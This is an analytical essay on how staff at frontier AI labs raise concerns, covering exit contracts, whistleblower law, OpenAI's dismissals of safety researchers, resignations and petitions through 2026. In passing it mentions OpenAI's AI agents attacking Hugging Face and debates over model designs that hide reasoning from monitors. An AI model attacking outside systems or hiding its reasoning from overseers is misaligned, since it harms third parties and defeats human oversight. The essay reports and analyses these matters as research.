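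Nanda's terms were much milder than OpenAI's. He was giving up extra money, not pay he had already earned. The clause also barred Anthropic from disparaging him, and it let him report crimes and make disclosures protected by British law. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer and released him when he asked. Still, he wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered refusing. Fair terms from a reasonable company produced the same silence as OpenAI's, at least for two years, and Nanda turned out to have little criticism to make.

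### What still binds staff in 2026

None of the main labs appears to publish its standard employment contract, so outsiders know about current terms mostly from general law, disputes and what departing staff choose to reveal.

| Lab | How staff can sell vested shares | Known use of non-disparagement terms | Bans on joining a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In sales the company permits, while it stays private | Exit papers until May 2024 | Void in California |
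| Anthropic | On the Nasdaq since November 2026, after any lock-up | Severance agreements until mid-2024 | Void in California |
| Google DeepMind | On the stock market | Not public | Up to a year for some London staff |
| Meta | On the stock market | Enforced against a former executive in 2025 | Void in California |
| xAI | On the stock market since SpaceX listed in June 2026, after any lock-up | Not public | Void in California, possibly valid in Texas and Tennessee |

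A lock-up is a period after a listing in which insiders cannot sell their shares. Once it ends, Anthropic and SpaceX will have no say in whether former employees can sell ordinary vested shares. OpenAI still has that power, so a critic there depends more on the company's goodwill, despite any promises it has made.

Unvested equity gives current staff at every lab a financial reason to avoid dismissal. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years loses $2.5 million if the company dismisses them after 18 months, even if their contract has no special clause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, refused to sign the exit papers. He says that he was about to receive his first equity, worth close to $1 million, and that the company offered it to him only if he signed. In late 2025, OpenAI told staff that new employees would no longer have to wait six months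 before any equity vested. This reduces what someone loses by leaving early, but not the much larger sum yet to vest.

Confidentiality is the restriction all the labs share. In principle it shouldn't stop anyone from talking to a director, who is entitled to know the company's secrets. But it can stop an employee from asking an outside expert whether a worry is serious enough to take to a director, especially if the employee isn't sure exactly what the rules forbid. Mikita Balesni wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and OpenAI says he and two colleagues broke clear policies. The three wrote that employees were now "unclear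 on where they stand", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

Arbitration settles disputes in private, so colleagues and directors may never hear what a former employee alleged. In 2019 Google stopped requiring employees to arbitrate disputes. In March 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, under a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. Meta disputes the book's claims, none of which concerned the safety of a frontier model. But other people at Meta who have signed such clauses now know that the company will enforce them.

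California does not enforce most non-compete terms, so employees there can move quickly to a rival, which gives them more bargaining power inside the company. Some Google DeepMind staff in London have had contracts that keep them out of rival labs for up to a year. They usually receive full pay during that time, but a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes every few months.

Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. A well-known researcher would probably have several offers by then, but a junior security analyst might not. Anyone partway through an application for permanent residence may have to repeat some of it with the new employer.

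## Whether people who raised concerns were punished

Unvested shares and work visas keep employees quiet only if they think they could be fired for speaking up. At least five people lost their jobs at OpenAI between April 2024 and October 2026 after raising concerns or arguing for more caution. Four say this was the reason, and the company denies it in every case.

### What someone has to prove

Most whistleblower laws require an employee to prove that they made a report the law protects, that the employer harmed them, and that the report helped cause the harm.

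Whether the law protects a report depends on its subject and who receives it. California's main whistleblower statute protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. They must report it to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The statute doesn't protect someone who confides in a researcher at an outside nonprofit. It also doesn't cover dangers that break no law, though a newer California law covers some warnings about AI.

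It is often hard to prove that someone lost their job for raising concerns, because few managers write down that they are punishing a critic. Under California's statute, and under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for complaints about fraud at listed companies, the employee has to show only that the report was a *contributing factor*, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if the employer also had good reasons. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. To show that the report contributed, employees usually rely on timing, managers' remarks, changing explanations, and evidence that the company treated other people more gently for the same conduct.

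The employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway. It needs clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the employee has to meet. Suppose an engineer reports a fraud in March and takes a customer database home in June. The company will probably win if it dismissed all four of the other employees who ever took data home, however angry the managers were about the report, but it will probably lose if it gave those four a warning.

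No court appears to have ruled on any of the OpenAI dismissals. The legal questions still help sort the evidence, but a lawful dismissal can frighten colleagues as much as an unlawful one.

### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes him as saying that executives made clear they were "very unhappy" he had shared his 2023 memo about espionage with some directors. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he said, adding that he then received an official warning from HR.

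On this account, the informal channel worked in that a fairly junior employee told directors about a risk and they questioned the executives responsible. But the executives also found out who had written to the board, and the directors do not seem to have protected him.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The immediate cause was that he had shared a document about safety and security measures with three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice at the time, and Mowshowitz wrote that several dozen former colleagues had supported him on that point. OpenAI also accused him of being "unforthcoming" when it questioned him. According to Aschenbrenner, the company told him that it was dismissing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the memo to the board.

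If someone at OpenAI did say that, the memo contributed to his departure. The company's defence would also fail, because it would have admitted that sharing the document deserved only a warning on its own. But an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure. She said the company appreciated them but disagreed with how he described its security.

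Aschenbrenner is the only public source for the conversation. Neither side appears to have published the written warning, which would show whether OpenAI objected to the memo's contents or to his sending it to directors. A lawsuit might also have failed at the first step, because poor security is not necessarily illegal.

The Information reported that OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at about the same time as Aschenbrenner, also over alleged leaks. Nothing public suggests that Izmailov had complained to directors. If the two men did much the same thing, his dismissal supports OpenAI's account, but the company has not explained what either allegedly disclosed. Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter because he objected to details of the wording, though he agreed that the directors should resign. A manager who disliked him could therefore have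 had several reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which ones mattered.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, cites a Wall Street Journal report that she warned the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

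OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, according to the Journal. She told the paper the allegation was "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

She raised her objections with colleagues, and nothing public shows that she took them to a director. The reason OpenAI gave didn't involve secrets, so the company's need for confidentiality can't explain this case as it might explain the others. Discrimination complaints usually produce documents, such as the complaint itself, interview notes and a finding. A complaint dated before she opposed the feature would be harder to dismiss as an invention than one that surfaced only after she had annoyed the product's backers. But employers have a duty to act on such complaints and good reason to protect the people who make them, so the documents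 are unlikely to come out without a lawsuit. The order of events is not enough to support Demand Progress's view that the case is evidence of AI companies ignoring safety warnings for profit.

### The leak inquiry of September 2026

More evidence exists about the dismissals of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, because all three gave their accounts in public within days.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, before joining OpenAI, that urged labs to preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author. In summer 2026, staff at several labs were discussing new model designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for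 companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version.

Hindustan Times republished the Journal's account of what happened next. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, he sent Greenblatt a copy with company secrets removed.

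Korbak was working on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The company had brought in METR, and Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI still appointed him to the team working with METR, which is some evidence that his objection had not harmed him. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him over OpenAI's Slack and over Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

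On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and its security investigators questioned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. Some of the phones showed that the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

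Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and the three say they were not its source and do not know who was. Korbak and colleagues add that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is only partly convincing as evidence that they were not the source, since someone who feared the new design might also have thought publicity would help stop it. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of being the source.

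### What the company told each of them

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects the three researchers' posts about their exit meetings. None of the researchers received a written explanation, so the second column of the table relies on their recollections.

| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
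|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR improperly, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but using it was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised the contact, and he checked with his managers | It had not approved Signal, but using it was not the sole reason |
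| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had permission, had asked IT to end it, and opened one sensitive message by accident | It had no problem with the access itself |

Disappearing messages could be evidence of a leak or just a habit, and they are weaker evidence the more honest people use them. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a particular researcher passed on secrets, and that 90% of people who do so would set messages to disappear. If 60% of honest researchers also use the setting, finding it raises the chance only to about 14%. If just 10% of honest researchers use it, the chance rises to 50%. Korbak says the practice is standard across Silicon Valley, which would put the chance closer to 14%. But disappearing messages also stop an employer from checking what a researcher told an outsider, and a company could reasonably forbid them for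 that reason alone. OpenAI has not published a rule that forbade them before September.

Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's directors his 2023 memo about Sam Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. If OpenAI treats disappearing messages as grounds for suspicion, employees who want to report concerns to a director lose one of the few ways to limit the risk to themselves.

Wang's case should be the easiest to check. An executive had given her access to an inbox for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, but IT failed to do so and her mail program mixed the executive's messages with hers. When she clicked on a sensitive one in September, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access. OpenAI would have the request, the report and a log of which messages she opened. If she opened only one, the dismissal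 is hard to reconcile with the company's promise to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but most employers would have dismissed her for opening dozens over many months.

### Balesni's director and the rumoured memo

The three wrote in their letter that Balesni had acted "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" and had believed that senior people supported him. None of them has named the directors, and no director has commented publicly. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Balesni does not say that OpenAI held his contact with the board against him, but that contact evidently didn't protect him.

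The letter also mentions rumours inside OpenAI, "including allegations about a shared board-level memo". The three wrote that nobody had raised the allegation with them and that they believed it was based on a mistaken assumption. They did not describe the memo, and OpenAI has not commented on it publicly.

If OpenAI relied on this allegation, it dismissed people without letting them respond to it, the same fault that the law firm WilmerHale found in the old board's dismissal of Altman. If OpenAI didn't rely on it, staff who hear the rumour that the three lost their jobs over a board paper may still stop helping directors with papers, even when a director has asked them to.

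### The letter and the replies

The three published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October. They wrote that until the week before, they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" at the company. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors in, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

One of OpenAI's research leaders responded in a memo to staff on 7 October, saying the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ. Two days later OpenAI published its statement denying that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement, which ETV Bharat reprints, refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had broken policies more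 than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

As far as staff can tell, three people complained to the company's overseers about a decision by its managers, and only the managers replied. The directors on the Safety and Security Committee may have looked into the matter privately, but they do not appear to have replied in public.

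On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to the summary in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted a promise that it would not dismiss staff who share safety information.

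A full answer to the question about other dismissals would be more useful than anything OpenAI has said so far. But the lawmakers wrote that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside group, which accepts a claim the three dispute. They admit talking to Greenblatt but deny giving confidential information to him or anyone else outside the company.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by late November. Members of Congress who write on their own behalf can't force a company to answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena. Casar had earlier led dozens of members in asking for details of the Hugging Face attack in August, and judged OpenAI's response "insufficient" because it left out the logs they wanted, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026).

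### Punishment, rule-breaking or a bad investigation

All three researchers were well-known internal critics, and OpenAI dismissed them within weeks of an embarrassing leak on the subject they campaigned about. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni wrote that the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Two of them had worked on an investigation whose findings made the company look bad. None of them can say which written rule they broke. In a lawsuit, failing to give a clear reason for a dismissal invites suspicion that the company had no good reason.

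On the other side, the leak was real and OpenAI had grounds to look for its source. Investigators also called in other employees, who apparently kept their jobs. Dismissing the three at the same hour looks harsh, but employers often do this when they suspect people of acting together, so that none can warn the others. Until then, OpenAI had tolerated the three researchers' public criticism, and Korbak had remarked that he was glad to be allowed to make it. Wang was one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition to slow frontier development. The company then endorsed the three researchers' recommendations, though Mowshowitz points out that it would have done so whether or not it meant to follow them.

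Balesni has raised another possibility. *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* (The Hans India, 2026) quotes his posts from late October, in which he wrote that part of him wished it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Investigators who had decided Greenblatt was the leaker would naturally have suspected whoever talked to him most, and those people were safety researchers because the company had assigned or allowed them to work with him. The inquiry could therefore have ended as it did even if nobody disliked their views.

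This last account fits the public evidence at least as well as deliberate punishment does, but it would not clear OpenAI. If Korbak's messages to an auditor's analyst helped get him dismissed, his safety work contributed to the dismissal, whatever his managers intended. In court, he would still have to show that California law protected those messages, which it probably did not because the analyst was outside the company. His internal complaint that METR was getting too little access went to the right people, but he would have to connect it to a breach of the law or to the risks that the state's new AI law covers.

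The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other employees its investigators questioned. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders, were not known as critics, and kept their jobs, there would be a strong case that OpenAI punished people for raising concerns. If OpenAI dismissed everyone who had used such messages, that case would be weak.

The vagueness may be deliberate. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and he then embarrassed the company by repeating it in interviews. Mowshowitz suggests this may have affected how OpenAI handled the three. Giving no reasons protects a company from one kind of criticism, but it also leaves the remaining staff without the information to judge what happened.

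### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Even if OpenAI's undisclosed evidence is damning and any fair-minded employer would have dismissed all three, their colleagues know only that three critics who worked with outsiders had to hand over their phones and were gone a week later. A researcher who wants to keep her job doesn't know what the real offence was, so she avoids anything that resembles what she knows of the case, even if the rules allow it. That includes calls with METR, Signal chats, and perhaps a frank proposal to a director.

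The phone checks may frighten people who never speak to outsiders. Staff who are worried about a leader usually discuss their concerns with a trusted colleague before they approach a director, as Sutskever did with Mira Murati. They will have fewer of these discussions if they think the company might read their messages.

So far the evidence for a chilling effect comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang said she was worried that "employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The dismissed employees have an interest in the claim, and no current employee has confirmed it by name, though frightened employees would be unlikely to. Mowshowitz noted in October that OpenAI's staff, who normally post a lot, had not commented on the dismissals.

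The dismissals did not stop all staff from talking to reporters. In November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources for a report that Anthropic and OpenAI employees considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. But the employees spoke anonymously to a journalist, and we don't know how many of them worked at OpenAI or whether they had first told anyone who could act on the warning.

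### What OpenAI could disclose

OpenAI has fair reasons not to publish its investigation, since doing so could expose a trade secret or an innocent colleague, or lead to a lawsuit. But the three have already discussed their cases in public, and Balesni invited the company to put its specific concerns to them in writing. OpenAI could send each of them a letter that names the rule, the conduct and the date, and let them decide whether to publish it. After asking so publicly for an explanation, they would find it awkward to withhold an ordinary one.

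An investigator who reported to the Safety and Security Committee could go further without revealing any secrets, by answering a few questions:

- Did a written rule forbid the conduct before it happened?
- Did the company put each allegation to the person concerned, including the one about the board memo?
- What happened to other employees who did the same thing?
- Had anyone involved in the decision objected to the three researchers' advocacy or to METR's access?

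These questions are narrower than the ones WilmerHale faced after Altman's return, and the answers would not threaten the chief executive's job, so the committee would be freer to publish them. Staff would still have to believe the investigator, but a finding that OpenAI had dismissed two other people for the same breach, neither of them a critic, would reassure them more than another statement that the company welcomes debate.

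OpenAI could also write the rules the three asked for. Mowshowitz called clear and good rules on working with outsiders "a key early test". In mid-November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, which at least make some conversations official. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff one of the four, Apollo Research, may speak to. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo generally can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees on the approved list will have less to fear from talking to an assessor than Korbak did, but the rest still don't know what OpenAI permits.

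### Why the known cases give no rate

We can't tell from these five cases how likely OpenAI is to punish someone for raising a concern. If 500 employees raised something serious with an executive or a director between 2024 and 2026, five dismissals would be 1% of them, but if only 25 did, it would be 20%. We would also need to know how often OpenAI dismissed other staff. If it dismissed 2% of them over the same period, a rate of 1% would mean that people who raised concerns were dismissed less often than their colleagues.

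The public record also leaves out cases on both sides. We don't hear about people who took a settlement and kept quiet, or whose managers moved them to dull work until they left. We also rarely hear about people who complained, won the argument and got promoted. The petition gives a rough idea of how much ordinary dissent goes unpunished. Even if Korbak and Balesni signed it along with Wang, more than 99% of its OpenAI signatories have not lost their jobs in any publicly reported dispute. But signing a petition is much safer than telling a director that an executive has lied, and outsiders don't know how many people have tried that.

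## How discontent becomes public

Employees who give up on the board, or never think of approaching it, can make a concern known in other ways. They can resign, with or without an explanation. They can sign an open letter, talk to a reporter, or answer a lawyer's questions under oath. Directors usually find out from the news, when everyone else does. What they learn depends on the form the complaint takes and how old it is by then.

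### Resigning quietly

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy. The group founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI said in its announcement that the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. In *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, Goldman (2024) attributes the split to concerns about safety.

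More than four years later, Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* reported that the Amodeis had described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). Toner attributed the phrase "psychological abuse" to the two executives who spoke to the board in October 2023. That may not be independent confirmation, because the phrase could have spread within the company and the Amodeis run a competitor. Still, a director who had called either of the Amodeis in early 2021 might have heard what the executives told the board nearly three years later.

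Directors learn from a quiet resignation who left and when, but almost nothing about why. People leave for money, boredom or family reasons, so a single departure is weak evidence of discontent. When several senior people leave together for the same new venture, a director has good reason to call them. They can no longer lose their jobs for talking, although until May 2024 OpenAI's exit paperwork might have made its former employees wary of answering.

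### Resigning with a statement

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. News also came out that month, according to Goldman, that OpenAI had failed to give the team the computing power it had promised.

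Directors could have checked that claim by asking how much computing power the company had promised, how much it had delivered and who had decided. Eleven days after Leike's post, the board created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. OpenAI did not present the committee as a response to Leike.

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said the company was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he had led and distributing its staff among other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. Platformer had described a similar sequence that June, with earlier examples from Meta and Google, in which employees meet resistance and speak out, and the company then disbands their team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Directors who want a briefing on that work then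 have no team leader to ask.

Some people resign so they can speak publicly, even though they have no complaint against their employer. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said that he wanted to talk freely about the dangers of AI and that Google had acted very responsibly. Benjamin De Kraker said he resigned from xAI in February 2025 because the company had told him to delete a post ranking its forthcoming model against its rivals or lose his job. His dispute was about what staff could say in public, and he made no claim about safety.

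### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of building models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He said that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

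Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up all his equity in the company, which vests after six. This makes his sincerity easier to believe than that of someone who leaves after years of vested pay. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make it "skip steps in the oversight process". An Anthropic director who investigated his resignation would therefore have found a prediction rather than an incident.

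His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). This gave the directors more specific information, and because Hubinger still worked there, they could ask him what a plan would need to contain.

Hindustan Times notes that Dario Amodei and Altman endorsed "pacing" frontier research after Coxon left. Both had already supported it in July, so his departure did not change their stated views. But on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Altman publicly promised embedded evaluators. The attack on Hugging Face and METR's report on it had already created a lot of pressure, and Coxon himself called the report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". His resignation probably affected the timing of the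 promise more than its content.

### A petition the leaders liked

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, lab employees published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI's capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

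The first day's list had 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). The total reached 1,324 within a week, and OpenAI's count eventually rose to 394. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz put the share of staff who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Jasmine Wang's guess that 8–10% of all frontier lab staff had signed therefore looks too high for every lab but Anthropic. Mowshowitz also found xAI conspicuously missing. Its staff may not have shared the concern, may not have heard about the petition in time, or may have been afraid to sign.

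The petition's signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

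Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. According to NZ Herald, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI staff had signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. Evidently, fewer people feel they have to hide their names when their chief executive agrees with them. Those who still did may have wanted to avoid journalists, online abuse or trouble with a future employer, but some may not have trusted their chief executive's endorsement.

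Directors learned from the petition only that employees shared a worry their executives already had. The signatories blamed competition and accused nobody at their own companies. Their personal comments were more useful. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote that efforts to reduce the risks might fail to keep up with the pace of development. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee exists to ask about that problem and could have invited him to explain. The comments also show that the signatories agreed on little. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

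In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI put more direct pressure on their own employers by signing a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time. A director could therefore learn of staff objections from the letter while there was still time to change a deal.

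Former employees have also publicly opposed a company decision. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief accusing the company of betraying its mission. Less than two weeks later a larger group of critics sent an open letter to the nonprofit's directors, Fortune reports. In May OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. Two state attorneys general were also reviewing the plan, so the public criticism was probably not decisive.

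### Leaks, a dossier and sworn evidence

Leaks can give directors details that a petition leaves out. In 2021 Frances Haugen passed a large collection of Meta's internal research to The Wall Street Journal. Directors can ask for a leaked document and read it. They can do much less with an anonymous recollection, because they can't question the source, and managers may try harder to find the leaker than to address the complaint.

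In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long compilation of complaints about OpenAI's governance, leaders and culture. They drew on lawsuits, press reports, social media posts and open letters, and much of the material was already public. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

A compilation of past incidents can help directors who joined later judge whether Altman's explanations are consistent. But the compilers were critics choosing evidence against the company, and several articles may rely on the same two or three people. A director would need to trace each claim to its original source before counting it as a separate complaint.

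Toner's memory of what Murati told the board in 2023 conflicts with Murati's later testimony. Nolan quotes a report by Hao that Murati told staff that year she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". If Hao's sources are right, Toner's memory is more accurate than Murati's testimony suggests.

Sworn evidence, such as Sutskever's deposition, is more reliable than a leak because witnesses can face prosecution for lying and opposing lawyers can confront them with their own messages. But lawyers choose what to ask about. In Musk's case against OpenAI, the two sides were disputing Altman's honesty, so a concern that helped neither side was unlikely to come up. Testimony also comes years after the decisions that a director might have changed.

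### How long the concerns took

| Concern | When someone held it or raised it inside | When it became public | Form | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use, Google and OpenAI staff | During negotiations with the Pentagon | February 2026 | Open letter | Probably weeks |
| The race to superintelligence, Coxon | By July 2026, when he signed the petition | September 2026 | Resignation post | Six weeks |
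| Neglect of safety work at OpenAI, Leike | Some time before he left | May 2024 | Resignation post | Probably months |
| Lax security at OpenAI, several employees | Before November 2022 | November 2026 | Anonymous sources | Four years |
| Meta's presentation of Llama 4's test results, Yann LeCun | After the model's release in April 2025 | January 2026 | Interview after leaving | Up to nine months |
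| Altman's management, Murati | September 2022 | March 2024, then spring 2026 | Press report, then testimony | 18 months, then three and a half years |
| Altman's honesty, Sutskever | By autumn 2022 | Late 2025 | Deposition | Three years |
| Altman's tactics, the Amodeis | By the end of 2020 | 2025 | A journalist's book | Over four years |
| Conduct of Meta executives, Sarah Wynn-Williams | By 2017 | March 2025 | Memoir | Over seven years |

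LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" Llama 4's results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests. Sutskever's vote against Altman was known within days, but he took three years to explain it.

The first four rows concern what a company was doing with its technology, and the other five concern the honesty or conduct of particular people. Three of the first four became public within months, while only one of the other five, LeCun's, took less than a year. Nine cases that reporters happened to cover, most of them from OpenAI, are far too few to establish a typical delay.

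### Debating the company, accusing a person

Hundreds of lab employees now publicly criticise the pace of AI under their own names. They very rarely accuse a named leader of lying or mistreating people before they leave the company or have to testify. All five people or pairs in the lower rows had left before they or a journalist gave the full account. Kokotajlo and Todor Markov had also left when they questioned Altman's word over safety and exit agreements.

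Murati and Sutskever accused Altman of dishonesty only in private while they worked for him, and most of the directors who publicly questioned his candour lost their seats. While still working at Anthropic, Hubinger said publicly that the company had no plan, but he did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

Fear is one explanation, but confidentiality rules could produce much the same pattern. Anyone can say that AI is moving too fast without revealing a secret, but an employee who says that the chief executive misquoted the company's lawyer has to disclose an internal conversation. The security warnings at OpenAI support the confidentiality explanation. They accused no one in particular, but they depended on confidential details about the company's code, and they took four years to become public.

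Complaints about leaders that require no inside information would help tell the two explanations apart. If current employees readily said that a chief executive's public statements were misleading, confidentiality would be the main obstacle. Coxon came close when he wrote that executives were more frightened than they admitted to the press, but he named none of them and was already leaving.

People may also hold back from personal accusations because they are unsure of the facts, have seen only one side of a quarrel, or worry about defaming someone. When employees argue loudly about policy but accuse nobody, their leaders might be honest. The policy arguments don't show directors whether they are.

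### The concerns that never come out

Concerns that nobody voices leave no record, so public cases can't show how many there were. Suppose 40 employees at a lab believe that a senior leader lies to the board. If 15% of those remaining leave each year, and 5% of the leavers eventually say something in public, then after four years about 19 will have left and one, on average, will have spoken. If half of the leavers speak, a group of about four would also produce one public complaint on average, so directors who see a single complaint can't tell from it how many employees share the concern.

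The people who speak publicly are also usually the ones who can afford to, as Leike could when he moved to Anthropic and Coxon could with his OpenAI equity. A junior engineer on a work visa may have seen just as much but have more to lose by speaking. The public record also leaves out concerns that managers heard and fixed, which makes the labs look worse than they are.

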